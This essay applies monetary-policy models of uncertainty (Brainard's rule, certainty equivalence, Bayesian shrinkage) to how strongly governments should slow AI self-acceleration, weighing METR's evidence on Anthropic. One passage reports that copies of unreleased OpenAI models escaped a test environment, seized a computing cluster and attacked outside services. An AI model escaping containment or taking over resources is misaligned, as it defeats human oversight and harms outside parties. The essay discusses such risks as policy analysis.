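# Cautious or forceful government responses to uncertain AI acceleration: Brainard attenuation and robust control

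## The policy problem and a simple model of it

Monetary economists have two well-known but conflicting answers to the question of how strongly a policymaker should react to bad news when nobody is sure how the economy works. William Brainard showed in 1967 that not knowing how well a policy works can justify a smaller reaction. Later economists using robust control, a method that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted from engineering to guard against worst cases, often found that a larger reaction was better.

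Central bankers take both cautious and forceful responses to uncertainty seriously. In *Monetary Policy under Uncertainty*, a speech he gave as chairman of the US Federal Reserve, Bernanke (2007) concluded that uncertainty may leave policy "attenuated or augmented", depending on which outcomes the policymaker thinks possible and how bad they would be. Attenuation means responding less than one would if certain of the model. In *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, Jefferson (2024), speaking as the Fed's vice chair, called the opposite "anti-attenuation".

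Governments now face a similar choice about artificial intelligence. There is evidence, much of it ambiguous, that AI systems are speeding up the research that produces their successors. Governments have to decide how hard to try to slow this acceleration before they know how fast it is or whether their measures work. The economists proved their results for interest rates and inflation. Applying them to AI is an inference, and its strength depends on how well each proof's assumptions fit the facts about AI.

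This AI self-acceleration is already under way in a modest sense. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the leading AI companies routinely use their best models to help build better ones. The models write code, fix bugs and grade other models' answers. A natural measure of the speedup is the acceleration factor, which is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate before AI contributed much to AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same comparison in its safety policy, with a threshold of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that the company had already crossed it.

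Toner and colleagues give two reasons a government might want to restrict any of this. As AI does more of the research, people understand and oversee less of it. Faster progress also leaves researchers, officials and the public less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond to it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, names three harms that could follow: AI that helps attackers design viruses or break into computers before defenders can catch up, loss of control over AI systems, and a concentration of power in whichever company has the best unreleased model. Loss of control is no longer purely hypothetical. By IFP's account, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Workshop participants broadly agreed that the extreme scenarios are possible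 but disagreed widely about how likely they are.

### The model

Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, sets out Brainard's problem in a form simple enough to borrow. One equation does most of the work:

y = x − kr + u

The first example is a central bank. The gap, y, is inflation minus the bank's target, and the bank wants it to be zero. According to Jefferson's figures, US inflation was 2.7 percent in March 2024 against a target of 2 percent, so y was 0.7; a year earlier, y was 2.4. The forecast gap, x, is the gap the bank expects if it does nothing. The instrument, r, is the amount by which the bank raises the interest rate. The policy effect, k, is how much inflation one unit of r removes. The shock, u, is something nobody can foresee, such as a sudden jump in the oil price. It can be positive or negative and averages zero.

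For AI, y is how far progress runs above or below the pace the government judges society can handle. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of capabilities to such a pace, so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". One could measure y in units of the acceleration factor. If society can cope with a factor of 1.5 and progress runs at 2.5, the gap y is 1. The gap the government expects if it leaves the companies alone is x, and r is the strength of its restriction, which might be a number of weeks of compulsory delay or a share of computing power that companies must move out of AI research. The policy effect k is how much one unit of restriction reduces the gap, and u covers surprises such as an unexpected breakthrough or a shortage of chips.

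The model makes the substantive assumption that k is positive, meaning that restriction slows AI development. Amodei (2026) defends a version of this assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that the risks depend on what builders and governments choose to do, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

The policymaker's loss is y², the square of the gap, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. A miss below the target is as bad as an equal miss above it. This symmetry is familiar to central banks, since inflation well below target usually comes with problems too.

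A negative gap, where AI progresses more slowly than society could safely absorb, hurts the people who would have had the benefits sooner. IFP lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the things a slowdown could postpone. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, makes the same point by recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. The target of zero is therefore a pace rather than a halt, and IFP thinks that a deliberately paced frontier might still advance much faster than AI does today. Squaring the gap treats misses in either direction as equally harmful, which they may not be. A government that fears an irreversible disaster will not think they are, so the square is a convenient starting point rather than a finding about AI.

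### Acting on the best estimate

Suppose first that there is no shock and the government knows k. It can then close the gap exactly by setting

r = x/k

With a forecast gap of 1 and a policy effect of 0.25, the right restriction is 4 units. (These numbers, like the others for AI below, are invented.) If x is negative, r is negative too. In that case a central bank cuts its rate, and a government would remove obstacles to AI research or subsidise it.

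Now put the shock back. The government cannot know the loss in advance, so it minimises the expected loss, which is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. Expanding the square gives

E[y²] = (x − kr)² + 2(x − kr)E[u] + E[u²]

The middle term vanishes because u averages zero. The last term is the variance of u. It does not depend on r, so policy cannot reduce it. Only (x − kr)² depends on r, and it reaches its minimum of zero when r = x/k. A larger variance of u therefore raises the expected loss but does not change the best response.

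Economists call this certainty equivalence. Under some assumptions, one should act on the best estimate as if one knew it to be true. This applies to shocks that arrive after the decision and also to uncertainty about how large the gap already is. The government can treat its error in estimating the gap as part of u, as long as the restriction does not change that error.

For example, suppose half of the government's advisers say the gap will be 0, half say it will be 2, and the government considers the two camps equally likely to be right. Its best estimate is 1, so it imposes 4 units of restriction, which lower the gap by 1. The gap will then be −1 if the calm advisers are right and +1 if the worried ones are, for a loss of 1 either way. If the government instead sided with the calm camp and did nothing, it would have an even chance of losing 0 or 4, an average of 2. Siding with the worried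 camp and imposing 8 units gives the same average. The middle response is best, even though neither camp would recommend it. Disagreement about the size of the gap is therefore not, on its own, a reason to respond less or more than the best estimate implies.

The result also holds when there are many periods and many decisions. Herbert Simon proved one version in 1956. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed that under certain conditions the best first step of a long plan is the step one would take if every uncertain quantity were equal to its mean. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, a lecture in computational economics, explains that one can then solve the problem in two steps, by finding the best rule for someone who can see the future and then replacing the future values in that rule with forecasts. In the lecture's numerical check, a decision maker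 steers a variable that carries 90 percent of its value into the next period. As the standard deviation of the shocks rises from 0 to 3, the strength of the best response stays the same, while the expected loss grows with the square of the standard deviation.

All this depends on a linear model, a quadratic loss and uncertainty that enters additively, as u does. Academic studies often assume that policymakers act as if certain, which, as the Bank of England has pointed out, treats their uncertainty as taking one particular form. Barlevy explains that under this form of uncertainty, a forceful policy and a passive one leave the policymaker equally exposed to u. But k multiplies r, so uncertainty about k matters more the harder the government pushes, and Brainard's case for a smaller response starts from this effect.

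### Risk and ambiguity

The example assigned probabilities to the advisers, but often nobody can do so. Economists speak of risk when a decision maker can attach one set of probabilities to what might happen, and of ambiguity when she cannot.

The standard illustration comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportions. Offered a prize for drawing a red ball, many people choose the first urn. Offered the prize for a black ball instead, they choose the first urn again. No single belief about the second urn fits both choices, because preferring the first urn for red implies that red has less than an even chance in the second, while preferring it for black implies that red has more than an even chance there. Ellsberg thought the behaviour deliberate and orderly. In his account,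 such people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates indicate, but they do not expect the worst. Experimenters, beginning with Selwyn Becker and Fred Brownson in 1964, found the behaviour he had predicted.

Some people dispute that this is a sensible way to decide. Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that you can toss a fair coin to choose which colour to bet on in the second urn, which gives you an even chance of winning whatever the urn holds. This works because the two bets are exact opposites, which a government's options seldom are. Barlevy also cites a broader objection from the economist Christopher Sims, that decision makers should assign their own probabilities and minimise expected loss even when they have little evidence. Barlevy answers that treating unknown possibilities as equally likely is itself an assumption about their likelihood, and that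 people who dislike making it are not obviously wrong.

I think uncertainty about AI self-acceleration is mostly like the second urn, judging by the evidence from people who have studied it.

 

Toner and colleagues found that people who expect rapid acceleration and people who expect a plateau hold different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not bring them to agree. Outsiders also lack much of the data. The evaluation group METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government can still assign a probability to each camp's view and average, as in the example above, but the result will depend heavily on the probabilities it picks. Robust control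 chooses a policy without those probabilities, by looking for the one that does best when a feared error in the model takes its most damaging form.

### Four things a government does not know

Whether uncertainty calls for a weaker or a stronger response depends on what the uncertainty is about. Four unknowns matter most.

1. The size of the gap, x. This combines two guesses: how fast AI will progress if the government does nothing, and how fast a pace society can handle. The second is partly a political judgement, and better measurement of AI will not settle it.

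2. The effect of policy, k. A rule might slow research a great deal, or companies might find ways around it. They might also hurry their work before the rule takes effect. Research could move abroad, too: Amodei warns that declining to build AI may simply leave it to authoritarian powers. Any of these would make k smaller than it looks on paper.

3. The persistence of the gap, ρ, which is the share of today's gap carried into the next period. With ρ at 0.5, a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.25 after two periods if nobody acts and no shock arrives. With ρ at 1.2 it grows to 1.44. Inflation that feeds on itself worries central bankers for this reason. In AI, better systems could speed up the researchers who build the next ones, and so on round the loop. Against that, Cotra notes that each improvement takes more work to find than the last, and Toner and colleagues make an explosive outcome conditional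 on there being no lasting bottlenecks.

4. The trade-off between safety and benefits. A central bank may have to accept lower output to bring inflation down, and it may not know how much. A government may not know how many cures or how much growth it gives up for each bit of added safety. The price depends on the measure. IFP favours moving researchers and computing power from the riskiest automated research into safety work and useful applications, which might cost little, whereas a ban on new data centres would also block uses of AI that carry no such danger.

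### Where the comparison with central banks fails

The equation has no units, and its algebra is the same whether y is inflation or AI progress. But a government will have trouble putting numbers in it.

A central bank has decades of data on inflation, forecasts and interest rates, from which it can estimate k by regression, as Barlevy describes. The estimate will be noisy, but the bank can at least dismiss values several standard errors away from it. No government has a comparable record of tightening and loosening restrictions on AI research, so governments must base their beliefs about k on argument and on analogies with other industries.

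Central banks also move often, and usually in small steps. Between September 2007 and the spring of 2008 the Fed cut its rate repeatedly, by between a quarter and three quarters of a percentage point each time, according to Jefferson. Each step produces information, and the bank can correct a mistake at its next meeting. In the 1990s Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, suspected that new technology was letting the economy grow faster without inflation, and persuaded his colleagues to wait one more meeting and see. Inflation fell, and waiting had done little harm. A law on AI research, by contrast, may take years to pass and as long to amend. If the gap compounds in the meantime, waiting does much more harm.

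The last difference is that AI policy has no agreed target. The Fed aims for 2 percent inflation on a published index, but there is no agreed index for AI, let alone an agreed number. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a speed-up on three of the four measures it examined but could not determine a precise growth rate. IFP calls the word "pacing" vague and says policymakers are poorly equipped to measure how fast AI research is being automated.

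Central banks also have to act on imperfect information. Bernanke described official statistics as incomplete, late and subject to revision. He also cited work by Athanasios Orphanides on the 1970s, when the Fed misjudged how much economic activity the United States could sustain and made serious policy mistakes as a result. The sustainable level of activity is probably the closest equivalent in monetary policy to the pace of AI progress that society can handle, and the Fed misjudged it despite having far more data than any government has about AI.

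## What the evidence of acceleration shows and how to weigh it

The most detailed evidence of AI self-acceleration comes from one company. In its November 2026 assessment, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. A government trying to quantify its forecast gap would probably start with this estimate.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that they saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked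 for nor received a chance to try those models.

### The capability index

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed. The index combines many benchmarks because models eventually get nearly everything on any single one right, and it then stops tracking progress. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that item response theory, a statistical method, puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so the index can estimate a model's score even if the model has taken only some of the tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones, and joins them to Epoch AI's public data, though few results link the two sets.

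METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its broader conclusion, that Anthropic is improving at around twice its rate of March 2024 to October 2025, also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with that conclusion, and METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and results that can be graded. METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to messier work.

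According to Brinsa, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's choice of which models to include or its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption matters because an ability scale has no natural unit. On one common version of the scale, going from 50 to 73 percent correct counts as the same improvement as going from 73 to 88 percent. If hard tasks lie further apart than this scale implies, the newest models, which are at the top, have improved faster than the index suggests. METR tried other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, and got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

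The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Unreleased models, by contrast, raise the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when recent internal models were added. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out a reading that the public models alone would allow, in which Anthropic made a single leap with Mythos Preview, the first of a new and larger family of models, and then continued at its old pace. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a leap followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data well. A leap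 and a steeper slope are different problems for a government using the model above, because y measures a pace, and a leap raises capability only once while a steeper slope keeps the gap open.

The index can also miss the gains that matter most for AI research. In August, Anthropic described an internal model, Model 2, as a noticeable improvement for its own staff. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the model scored only 1.5 points higher on AECI, or about a month of progress. It did much better on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that the company deliberately did not give it broad general skills. If he is right, a laboratory could build models that are very good at AI research while the index barely rises.

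### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it says other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the effects of the causes are additive and progress now runs at twice the old rate, AI contributes 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and progress without AI's help would run at 1.2 times the old rate.

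METR calls the 80 percent figure very uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff do not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. For now, AI mostly helps people do research, since METR found that it cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

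*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's comment thread begun in 2024, offers a rival explanation, which is that Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of reasoning training a year late. This training uses reinforcement learning to teach models to work through a problem at length before answering. The industry's best scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time that OpenAI introduced reasoning models. When nostalgebraist separated the companies, that speed-up turned out to be almost entirely OpenAI's. Each company sped up once, to about twice its earlier rate, but Anthropic did not do so until late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, because the coding agents of 2024 were not good enough.

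This would also help explain why METR's ratio drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers, since the industry's earlier growth already contained OpenAI's speed-up. It fits METR's view of late 2025, but fits less well with METR's claim that AI is the main reason progress remains fast a year later. METR's reasons for that claim are redacted, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

The cause of the acceleration matters for policy even if the measured rate is the same. A rule that limits the use of AI in research could have a large effect, k, if AI assistance drives the acceleration, but would have a much smaller one if reasoning training drives it. The cause also affects whether the gap will compound.

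### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so the growth rates of the two add up. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and total progress doubles, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before. She suggests 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which simple algebra supports. If a is the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms, their growth rate must rise by a factor of 1 + 1/a, which is 3 if a is one half and 2.5 if a is two thirds. Because she is unsure about both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, she carries forward a range of 2 to 3.

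The next step concerns experiments. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so working faster does not speed up discovery in proportion. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard way for economists to combine two inputs, and gives labour and experimental compute equal weight:

discoveries = √(labour × compute)

With compute fixed, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. That gives her range of 4 to 9.

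Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold progress at its new rate. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the speed-up might need to be about tenfold, equivalent to every researcher at Anthropic doing ten days of work each day.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which is close to Cotra's figure. This agreement is only weak support, because staff voted with emoji reactions and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure is also sensitive to the equal weights. If labour had a weight of 0.7 in discovery, the range of 4 to 9 would become about 3 to 5, and with a weight of 0.3 it would become 10 to 39.

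The share of earlier progress that came from algorithms also matters. If algorithms accounted for nearly all of it, Cotra's first factor falls to about 2, and the second step then requires only four times the labour.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research. Some components were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

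This seems to contradict METR's finding, but the two companies may really differ. Cotra's arithmetic also shows how AI could help a great deal without changing an index much. Under her assumptions, if AI doubled the speed of DeepMind's researchers, the rate of algorithmic discovery would rise by 41 percent and overall progress by 20 to 30 percent, an increase that would be easy to miss in noisy data.

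Epoch AI used public data to study the whole industry and found a speed-up on three of four measures. To check that arbitrary choices had not produced this result, its researchers selected the data in four ways. The first version used only models that set a new record, the second used only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the third used the best score available on each day. The fourth drew straight lines between records, so that a company would not seem to progress faster just because it released models more often. The researchers fitted eight curves to each version, ranging from a constant rate of progress to faster and faster growth. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

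The evidence that AI progress has accelerated is therefore stronger than the evidence of how much. But public data cannot identify the cause, and the reasoning models of 2024 would have produced a speed-up whether or not AI had helped build them.

### The doubling threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's account of the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to compute or other inputs.

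This baseline differs slightly from METR's. If Anthropic had an unusually slow period before October 2025, METR's ratio will overstate the speed-up relative to the fastest earlier rate. But if AI was already helping by 2025, METR's baseline is too high, which makes its ratio too low.

Anthropic's public statements have moved towards the threshold. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report, as Brinsa describes it, put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

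In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These views are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, and crossing it does not by itself mean that disaster is likely.

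Company evidence can be weak. In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey in which the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other information, including its own tests of the model.

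### Shrinking a noisy signal

METR informally weighed a weak survey against what it knew from elsewhere. Bayesian statistics does this with a formula. It starts with a prior, the belief held before seeing the new evidence, and moves it towards the evidence by an amount that depends on how reliable each is. Equivalently, it shrinks the estimate suggested by the evidence towards the prior.

Suppose that before METR's assessment, a government believed the acceleration factor was about 1.2. This assumed prior falls within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz.

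The calculation uses logarithms because the factor is a ratio, so doubling and halving should count as equal changes in opposite directions. The natural logarithm of 1.2 is 0.18, and that of METR's 1.9 is 0.64. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation, p, of 0.2 in logarithms, so the government is 95 percent sure that the factor lies between about 0.8 and 1.8. The standard error of the signal, s, is about 0.16, because the ends of METR's 95 percent interval, 1.5 and 2.8, are 0.62 apart in logarithms, and a 95 percent interval is 3.92 standard errors wide.

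The weight on the signal is

w = p² / (p² + s²) = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0256) = 0.61

and the new estimate is

0.18 + 0.61 × (0.64 − 0.18) = 0.46

Converting back from logarithms gives a factor of about 1.6, with a 95 percent range of roughly 1.2 to 2.0. The answer depends on how firmly the government held its prior and how noisy the signal is:

| Prior's standard deviation | Signal's standard error | Weight on the signal | Estimated factor |
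|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 61% | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 28% | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 86% | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 28% | 1.4 |

A small change in the estimate can change policy a lot. If society can handle a factor of 1.5, the gap is 0.4 using METR's raw figure and 0.1 using the shrunken one. With the policy effect of 0.25 used earlier, the restriction falls from 1.6 units to 0.4.

Whether the factor exceeds a fixed threshold is even more sensitive to the prior. The chance that it exceeds 2 is about 37 percent based on the AECI figure alone, and about 3 percent with the prior included. The second number shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because it comes from an invented prior and leaves out the redacted evidence that led METR to say "around twice". But two officials could read the same measurement, make no mistakes, and still disagree about whether Anthropic had probably exceeded its own threshold.

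Shrinkage differs from Brainard's attenuation, although both lead the government to do less than the evidence first suggests. Shrinkage changes only x, the estimate of the gap. Certainty equivalence still applies to the new estimate, so the government should set r = x/k to close the whole estimated gap. Brainard's attenuation puts r below x/k because k is uncertain, even if the government knows x perfectly.

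Shrinkage can also lead to more restriction than the raw signal would. A government that had expected a factor of 2.5, with the same standard deviation, would lower its estimate only to 2.1 after seeing METR's 1.9. An official who has shrunk the estimate and then argues for a weaker response because the data are noisy is counting the noise twice.

### When the analysts' choices matter more than the noise

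The calculation used METR's confidence interval and left out the range of 1.1 to 2.9 that came from different analysis choices. Treating this wider range as a larger standard error would be a mistake.

A standard error describes random variation. If METR tested the same models on many more questions of the same kind, the errors would tend to cancel and the interval would narrow. More questions would not cancel the error from a wrong assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, and one assumption may be right and the rest wrong. Most of them fit the data about equally well, so there is no obvious way to say how probable each one is, which makes this uncertainty much closer to ambiguity than to risk.

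The choice can even change the direction of policy. With the same prior and standard error, the two ends of METR's range give estimated factors of about 1.1 and 2.1. If the safe pace is 1.5, the gaps are about −0.4 and 0.6. The government should remove obstacles to AI research in the first case and restrict that research in the second.

A committed Bayesian would average over the assumptions, but even an equally weighted average would depend on which assumptions METR happened to try. If METR had tried three more that gave low ratios, the average would have fallen without anyone learning anything about AI. Some of this ambiguity may become ordinary risk as companies build new models, because the competing versions of the index can predict different scores for those models. The redacted evidence is harder to deal with because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine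 it.

### The companies supply the data

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that most details about the technology and its risks have come from AI companies. Governments watching AI therefore largely rely on those companies for information, whereas a central bank does not have to ask the firms it regulates for the inflation rate.

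METR is independent in some important respects. It is funded by donations, takes no payment from the companies it evaluates and, according to Brinsa, kept sole control over its methods and conclusions. But Anthropic controlled the evidence. It could redact non-public information without METR's agreement, and did so on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic, received a job offer and declined it.

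Unlike random noise, a bias from a company's choices does not average out, and its direction is hard to guess. A company that fears restriction has a reason to make its progress look slow, while one that is about to sell shares, as Anthropic was in November, may want investors to think its progress is fast. Anthropic's chief executive was also calling for the whole industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration helps his case. These incentives do not imply that Anthropic misreported anything, but they do mean that a government should be less sure of the signal than METR's interval suggests. Tying restrictions to one index would also give companies a new reason to care about its value.

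The signal may become less precise. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with models close to the top score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. If the standard error doubles, the same reading of 1.9 moves a Bayesian government's estimate only to 1.4 (last row of the table). The government would respond less to bad news because its measurements had become less precise, even if the acceleration was just as fast.

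A government can demand better data. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment. Officials could then examine the case for attributing 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though they would still have to choose among versions of the index that fit equally well.

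## Why an uncertain policy effect calls for a smaller response

Suppose a government forecasts a gap of 1. Under certainty equivalence, it should restrict AI research until it expects the gap to be zero, but only if it knows how much each unit of restriction achieves. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) showed that, with the same linear model and squared loss, the best response is smaller when the policymaker knows only the average effect and how widely the effect varies around it.

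### Brainard's rule

Let k now stand for the average policy effect, and k + e for the effect that the restriction turns out to have. The error e averages zero and has variance σ². The gap is then

y = x − (k + e)r + u

If e and u are independent of each other, squaring this and taking the average gives

E[y²] = (x − kr)² + σ²r² + E[u²]

The term (x − kr)² is the square of the average gap that remains after the restriction, and E[u²] is again the variance of the shock. The new term, σ²r², is zero if the government does nothing and quadruples if the restriction doubles.

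The expected loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to r is zero:

−2k(x − kr) + 2σ²r = 0

Solving for r gives Brainard's rule:

r = kx / (k² + σ²)

When σ² is zero, this is the earlier answer, x/k. Any positive σ² enlarges the denominator and makes the response smaller.

If k = 1, σ² = 0.25 and x = 1, the rule gives a response of 1/1.25, or 0.8. Excluding the variance of u, this response has an expected loss of 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.8², or 0.20. The full response of 1 closes the gap on average but has an expected loss of 0.25. Doing nothing has a loss of 1.

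Suppose each unit of restriction lowers the gap by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal chances, so that the average is 1 and the variance is 0.25, as above. The full response leaves a gap of 0.5 if the restriction is weak and −0.5 if it is strong, for a loss of 0.25 either way. Easing off to 0.8 leaves a gap of 0.6 in the weak case and −0.2 in the strong case, for losses of 0.36 and 0.04. The average loss falls to 0.20. Easing off helps because each unit of restriction moves the gap three times as far in the strong case as in the weak one, so reducing the overshoot lowers the loss by more than adding to the shortfall raises it.

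The price is that the government expects to miss its target. On average a fifth of the gap remains, and the government accepts this in exchange for a less volatile result. Gordon (1978), in *What Can Stabilization Policy Achieve?*, put the rule in these terms, as advice to close only a fraction of the expected gap. The fraction is k²/(k² + σ²), so it depends on how large the standard deviation of the effect is compared with its average. For an average effect of 1 and a forecast gap of 1:

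| Standard deviation of the effect | Best response | Expected loss from the best response | Expected loss from the full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.059 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.800 | 4.000 |

Modest uncertainty about a policy's effect hardly changes the best response. If the standard deviation of the effect is a quarter of its mean, the government should do 94 percent of what it would do if certain, and this adjustment barely improves the expected outcome. The rule halves the response only when the standard deviation is about as large as the mean.

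### Responding less is different from waiting

The rule scales the response down but never to zero. The first small step always helps, because it lowers the average gap in proportion to its size, while the variance it adds depends on the square of its size. With the numbers above, a restriction of 0.01 lowers the squared average gap by about 0.02 and adds only 0.000025 in variance. This holds even if the effect is so uncertain that the restriction might backfire, as long as it helps on average. (A policymaker who cares only about the worst case may stop altogether in that situation, as the next section explains.)

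Doing nothing can be a much worse mistake than ignoring uncertainty about k. In the main example, a government that ignores the uncertainty and responds in full loses 0.05 more than it needs to, while one that does nothing loses 0.80 more, sixteen times as much. The full response is worse than nothing only when the standard deviation of the effect exceeds its average, as in the last row of the table. A smaller package would still beat both options in that case, but a legislature that must vote a fixed package up or down might reasonably vote it down.

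Alan Blinder, an economist who was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, distinguished caution from delay. In a speech to a business audience, *The Strategy of Monetary Policy* (Blinder, 1995), he said that waiting until inflation or unemployment rose and then responding forcefully was sure to fail, because interest rates work slowly. He called this the "Bunker Hill strategy", after the order to hold fire until one could see the whites of the enemy's eyes. He acknowledged that it was tempting, since the Fed's forecasts were mediocre a year ahead and worse beyond that, economists disputed its theories, and its statistics gave only an average of past episodes. But in one of the Fed's models, raising interest rates by one percentage point for two years had essentially no effect on inflation for about six quarters, and the effect peaked only after three and a half to four years.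 Blinder said that by the time inflation is visible, the central bank is about two and a half years too late.

He recommended acting early on fallible forecasts, taking care not to "oversteer the ship", and changing course as information came in. Brainard's rule justifies the restraint. The reason to act early is that policy takes time to work, a delay that Brainard's one-period model leaves out. A law on AI research would also take a long time to work, so a government that fully accepted Brainard's reasoning might still have to act before the evidence was clear.

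Brainard's rule concerns only the size of a response. Economists sometimes use "gradualism" for any attenuated response, which makes it easier to confuse size with timing. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, reserves "caution" for a smaller cumulative response and treats the path of interest rates over time as a separate question. A central bank can reach a large total response in small steps, or make a small response all at once.

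His model also leaves out learning, because the policymaker acts only once. A government that can revise its rules has some reason to do more at first, since a larger restriction makes it easier to estimate k despite the noise from u. But a mistaken restriction may be hard to repeal.

### When the effect moves with the shock

The derivation assumed that e and u are independent. Brainard also considered the case where they are related. If c is their covariance, the expected loss gains a term:

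E[y²] = (x − kr)² + σ²r² − 2cr + E[u²]

and the best response becomes

r = (kx + c) / (k² + σ²)

A positive c means that the restriction tends to remove more of the gap when AI progress turns out faster than forecast, which is when the government most needs it to work. The government should therefore use more of it than if c were zero. With the same numbers as before and c = 0.1, the response rises from 0.8 to 0.88. At c = 0.25 it reaches 1, the response the government would make if it knew k. When c is above 0.25, the response is larger than 1, so uncertainty about the effect of policy can call for a more aggressive response even in Brainard's model.

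A positive c would also justify a little restriction when the forecast gap is zero. With c = 0.1, the best response is then 0.08. The government would accept a slightly worse outcome on average to limit the damage from a surprise.

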